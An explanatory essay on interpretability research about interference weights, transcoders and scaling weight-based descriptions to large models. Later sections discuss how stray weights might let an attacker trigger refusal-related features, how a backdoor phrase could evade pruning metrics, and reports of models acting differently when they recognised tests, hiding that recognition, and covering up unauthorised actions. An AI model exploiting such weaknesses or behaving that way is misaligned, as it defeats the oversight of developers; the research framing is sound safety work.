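Shone and Dunlap of Anthropic describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires on text about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes "John". They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that the many neurons involved in recalling a fact generally represent concepts related to it.

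Neurons can be useful without a full description of the network. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### What clean neurons would leave unexplained

These findings are mostly about activations, while interference weights are connections. Silencing 92% of the neurons on a token shows that few of them matter for that token, but not that each neuron has few meaningful connections, because the set of active neurons changes from token to token while the virtual weights stay the same.

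*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* makes a related distinction between polysemantic neurons, which are an observation, and superposition, which is one possible explanation for them. Features could, for instance, lie at right angles to one another, without overlapping, and still not line up with single neurons. So Cammarata could be right about why neurons looked confusing even if features overlap in the residual stream.

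Shone and Dunlap explain that a neuron always adds the same vector to the stream, multiplied by its activation. In the tiny model, the vector for a neuron that promotes "John" would have only 256 numbers to set 4,096 weights, so even if training set the weight to "John" perfectly, many of the other weights would be side effects.

Replacing the tiny model's 4,096 transcoder features with its 1,024 neurons would also leave most of its virtual weights unchanged. The total would fall from 331 million to about 240 million, and 210 million of those connect tokens and positions to logits or to each other without passing through the MLP. These include the direct weight from "IN" to "utions", so a better account of neurons cannot explain that weight away, although a better grouping of tokens might change how one describes it.

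### How to recognise a better set of units

Turner and colleagues propose using their measurements to test any set of units. With a good set, researchers should be able to discard the vast majority of weights as ineffective or harmful and interpret the small, helpful set that remains. Effectiveness and helpfulness can be applied to any set of units because both measure changes in the model's final predictions, in nats.

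The number of surviving weights is not enough to compare descriptions fairly. Goodfire's researchers describe an extreme case in which every input gets its own component, built to reproduce the right output. Only one component is needed at a time, but together they are just a lookup table. A fair comparison would therefore also count the units and whatever it takes to define them, such as the 8,000 scores in the grouped table of English and French, and would measure the loss on new text. Even with good units, one would still have to work out how paths combine and how the other tokens' scores affect each token's probability in the softmax.

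The figures reported for the alternatives do not yet allow this comparison. The test measures how many connections have to stay for all text at once, but VPD's 205 pieces and Goodfire's 7.8% of neurons measure what matters on one token, and the OpenAI circuits cover one task each. The tiny model would be convenient for trying the test on neurons, because neurons reproduce the MLP exactly and need no correction for a transcoder's error. One could write out the 240 million weights, prune them by effectiveness, and see whether fewer than 50 million are enough to keep the rise in loss to 0.07 nats, the result with transcoder features.

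## Applying the measurements to larger models

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* says that the two measurements "do not scale nicely to frontier models", except for the families of weights that connect to the logits. Larger models have far more weights to measure, and in models with more than one layer, many of these weights do not have a fixed value.

### The number of weights

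The largest transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, has 30 million features. That gives 9 × 10¹⁴ ordered pairs of features, about 2.7 million times the number of virtual weights in the tiny model. A feature can only affect later layers, so only about half of these pairs need a weight. Storing those weights at two bytes each would take about 900 terabytes, excluding all paths through attention heads. A billion features, which Olah and colleagues fear may be necessary, would give 10¹⁸ ordered pairs.

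Only about 235 of the 30 million features are active on a typical token, which gives about 55,000 ordered pairs of features that are active together. Even if no pair ever occurred twice, a billion tokens would cover only 6% of all the pairs. ERA and TWERA would be zero for the rest, whether the connection between the two features is useless or matters only on rare text.

Effectiveness takes more computation than those scores because a weight can matter by keeping its target feature inactive, so the program has to check every later feature that an active source connects to. That is about 3.5 billion weights per token, compared with 8,192 on the tiny model's direct path from tokens to features.

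Measuring helpfulness would also take far more text. If the connections between features jointly lower the loss by 10 nats compared with guessing, the average weight would account for about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ nats. By the earlier rule of thumb, confirming that such a weight is helpful would take about 350 trillion tokens, or 175 times the size of *Common Corpus*. Classifying the most important weights would take far less, but most of the others would remain unclassified.

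### What more layers change

The tiny model's formula for a weight into a feature relies on the feature having a fixed effect on the logits. In a deeper model, a feature also changes later features and attention patterns, so its effect on the output depends on the text. To find out what a weight into the feature does, a researcher has to rerun the later layers or use a gradient, which misses the effect of features switching on or off.

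Attention also creates many routes between two features. At each layer between them, a signal can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads. With ten layers of 16 heads each, there are 17¹⁰ routes, or about two trillion. Each route has its own fixed product of matrices, but how much signal it carries depends on the attention patterns.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (2025), Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues avoided this explosion by extracting features from the residual stream at every layer. Each connection then spans one layer, so several heads in that layer may contribute to it, but it never passes through a chain of heads in different layers. However, these connections can also go through the original MLP, so they are no longer linear, and the researchers warn that they may be valid only for the prompt under study. Two alternatives that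 kept the transcoders produced larger reconstruction errors.

The attention scores also become more complicated. In the tiny model, each score is the sum of only four QK weights, but in a deeper model, every active feature at one position can interact with every active feature at the other. With 100 active on each side, a score has 10,000 terms. If the 30 million features are spread evenly over the layers, a head halfway up the model can read about 15 million of them on each side, so that one head has about 2 × 10¹⁴ QK weights. Rotary embeddings also make the weight between two features depend on how far apart the features are in the text.

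Some of these interactions are easy to interpret on a single prompt. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The model completes it with "Sally". The attention heads involved attend to the first "Sally" partly because a feature for the names of aunts and uncles is active there. When the researchers removed that feature from the input to the heads' attention scores, the model predicted generic aunts' names instead.

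To get this effect, they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they held the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads otherwise compensate by attending to the name themselves. This would be a problem for any score computed by removing one weight at a time, because an important connection could seem useless if another part of the model takes over when it is gone. The tiny model has only one layer of heads, so no later head can compensate in this way.

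Normalization scales all these connections by a varying amount, as the GPT-2 Small measurements showed. Ameisen and colleagues fix the scale at its value on each prompt, so their description is again local.

Transcoder errors also accumulate from layer to layer. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest transcoder for 18L, the 18-layer research model, on prompts where the original model's top prediction was correct but not highly confident. When the transcoder replaced the MLPs, the top prediction stayed the same only half the time. In the tiny model, a single correction to the logits fixed the transcoder's error. A deep model needs corrections at every layer, and those corrections feed into later features, so the virtual weights explain less of what those features do.

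### What still works

The formulas for weights into a logit still apply and still do not require rerunning the model. If the model normalizes the stream before the unembedding, a researcher can divide the activation by the scale measured on that token and hold the scale fixed when removing the weight. The result is exact for the direct connection but leaves out an early feature's effects through later layers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would require 50,000 running totals per feature, few enough that a researcher could easily check the list of tokens that a feature appears to promote.

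For other weights, Olah and colleagues suggest making the compute-intensive measurement on a small sample and using it to check scores that take less compute, such as ERA. This is easier because the features are sparse. If 235 of 30 million are active at a time, the average feature is active on about one token in 128,000. One pass over 128 million tokens would therefore yield about 1,000 uses of a typical feature, and researchers would need to rerun the model only on those contexts. Testing 1,000 weights this way would take about a million reruns, which is feasible for a well-funded laboratory.

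Nearly all the weights in a purely random sample would have no measurable effect. A sample of the weights with the highest ERA would omit strong inhibitors, which can have an ERA of zero, so it could not reveal that the score misses them. A fair check would therefore include some weights chosen for their raw size and some chosen at random.

Studying a narrower subject also makes the problem smaller. In their study of addition, Ameisen and colleagues kept only the features that fired on at least ten of the 10,000 prompts. This filter would keep a feature for sums whose first number ends in 6 and second in 9, which would fire on 100 prompts, but remove a feature for one exact pair of numbers, which would fire on only one.

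If 3,000 of 30 million features passed such a filter, the number of ordered pairs would fall from 9 × 10¹⁴ to 9 million, fewer than in the tiny model. The filter also removes many stray connections by leaving out features unrelated to arithmetic, which probably explains why most of the remaining connections made sense. But the restricted description leaves out anything the same features may do in other contexts. Describing a model subject by subject in this way would also miss the connections between subjects.

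### Whether interference weights matter for safety

A global description would be much easier to produce if researchers could ignore interference weights. Olah and colleagues think the possibility of global analysis may depend mainly on whether researchers can ignore these weights.

Olah and colleagues think it quite likely that alignment research can ignore interference weights, or at least that these weights matter much less than real ones. They argue that interference weights are essentially noise, because they do not help the model and would mostly disappear if one could train the written-out model directly. Alignment research is largely about whether training has given a model goals or strategies that its developers do not want. A strategy that training has reinforced should depend on connections that were useful during training, and interference weights were not. But Olah and colleagues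 are not fully convinced, and they write that the claim "warrants serious scrutiny".

One reason for doubt is the hypothesis that interference weights help cause adversarial examples. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 235 features are active, each with an activation of 1 and a stray weight of either 0.05 or −0.05 into a feature that switches on at 3. On ordinary text the signs are mixed, and the stray contributions typically add up to about 0.8 in either direction. If an attacker could find an input that activates 235 features whose weights are all positive, the total would be 11.75, and the feature would switch on without anything it normally responds to. If that feature helped the model recognize a harmful request or decide to refuse one, the attacker could exploit this.

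This is a reason to worry about misuse even if interference weights don't contribute to a model's goals. But this is still a hypothesis, and Turner and colleagues measured the tiny model's weights only on text from its training corpus.

The measurements also don't fully match the argument, which is about noise, meaning weights that served no purpose in training. Effectiveness and helpfulness identify weights that do little or do harm on average over ordinary text, and some of those may have a purpose.

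Suppose someone has trained a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase. A weight in that mechanism might change the predictions by one nat whenever the phrase appears. If the phrase appears once in a trillion tokens, the weight's effectiveness is 10⁻¹² nats. In the tiny model, a weight with that effectiveness would have been among the first 45% removed, because the cutoff at that point was about 9 × 10⁻¹² nats. The phrase would probably not appear in the 537 million tokens used for scoring, so the weight's measured effectiveness could be zero.

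A weight can also become important because an unusual input changes the rest of the model's prediction. If other paths normally keep the probability of a weight's target token at 0.00001 but an unusual input raises it to 0.2, the factor pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) makes the weight count about 16,000 times as much on that token.

Helpfulness is also limited as a measure for safety work because it depends on the loss. A weight that helps predict text can also support dangerous behaviour, and "harmful" here means only that a weight makes predictions worse. Companies train commercial models further with other objectives, so the next-token loss on ordinary text is only part of what shaped them.

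Researchers can calculate effectiveness without a correct next token, so they could measure it on attempted attacks or on records of a model misbehaving and compare the results with those from ordinary text. They would keep the weights that matter only on the unusual text. This works only for kinds of text that someone has thought to include.

### Two teams change their priorities

Two of the largest groups that might have taken on this problem have moved towards more immediate safety work. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, describes how its mechanistic interpretability team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to working on problems where success is easier to test.

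The team was disappointed with progress in the more ambitious work, including its own. It lists several obstacles that also affect weight-based descriptions: superposition across layers, persistent errors in extracted features, and models compensating when researchers remove a part. Models now work over long conversations and use tools, so explaining a single prediction covers less of their behaviour. Models designed to be interpretable show no sign of becoming cheap enough to replace the leading ones.

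The team also argues that partial understanding is often enough. Its main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, in which the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

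Google DeepMind still calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several", but wants to judge it by its performance on practical tasks. The team spent much of 2024 improving the accuracy and sparsity of sparse autoencoders, and concluded that it had learned little from those measures about whether the features were useful. The same objection applies to the pruning results for the tiny model, since low loss at a given density does not show what the remaining weights could be used for.

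At Anthropic, Lindsey gives three reasons for the shift announced on 3 December 2026 that are about present needs:

- Researchers need to catch misaligned behaviour during training and use, and to anticipate how training will affect later models.
- Reading a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
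- AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, so developers need to find out why.

Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such method. One language model turns an activation vector into a written description, a second tries to reconstruct the vector from that description, and both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. Joshua Batson and Jeff Wu, who worked on the tiny model, co-wrote the paper.

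Neither team has ruled out global descriptions, and Anthropic published the tiny-model work in the year its priorities were changing. But the open problems at scale need sustained research with uncertain results, which is hard to fit into 6 to 18 months. The parts most likely to continue are those useful on their own, such as checking a feature's weights into the logits during an investigation.

A description of the weights could still help predict what a model would do on inputs that nobody has tried, whereas activations can only be read once the model has been given an input. Google DeepMind suggests a suitable test, which is to use one's understanding of a model to construct adversarial examples by hand. Someone could pick a feature, list its incoming interference weights, and build an input that uses them together to activate the feature. If that worked reliably, it would support the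 hypothesis about adversarial examples and give safety researchers a practical reason to study interference weights.
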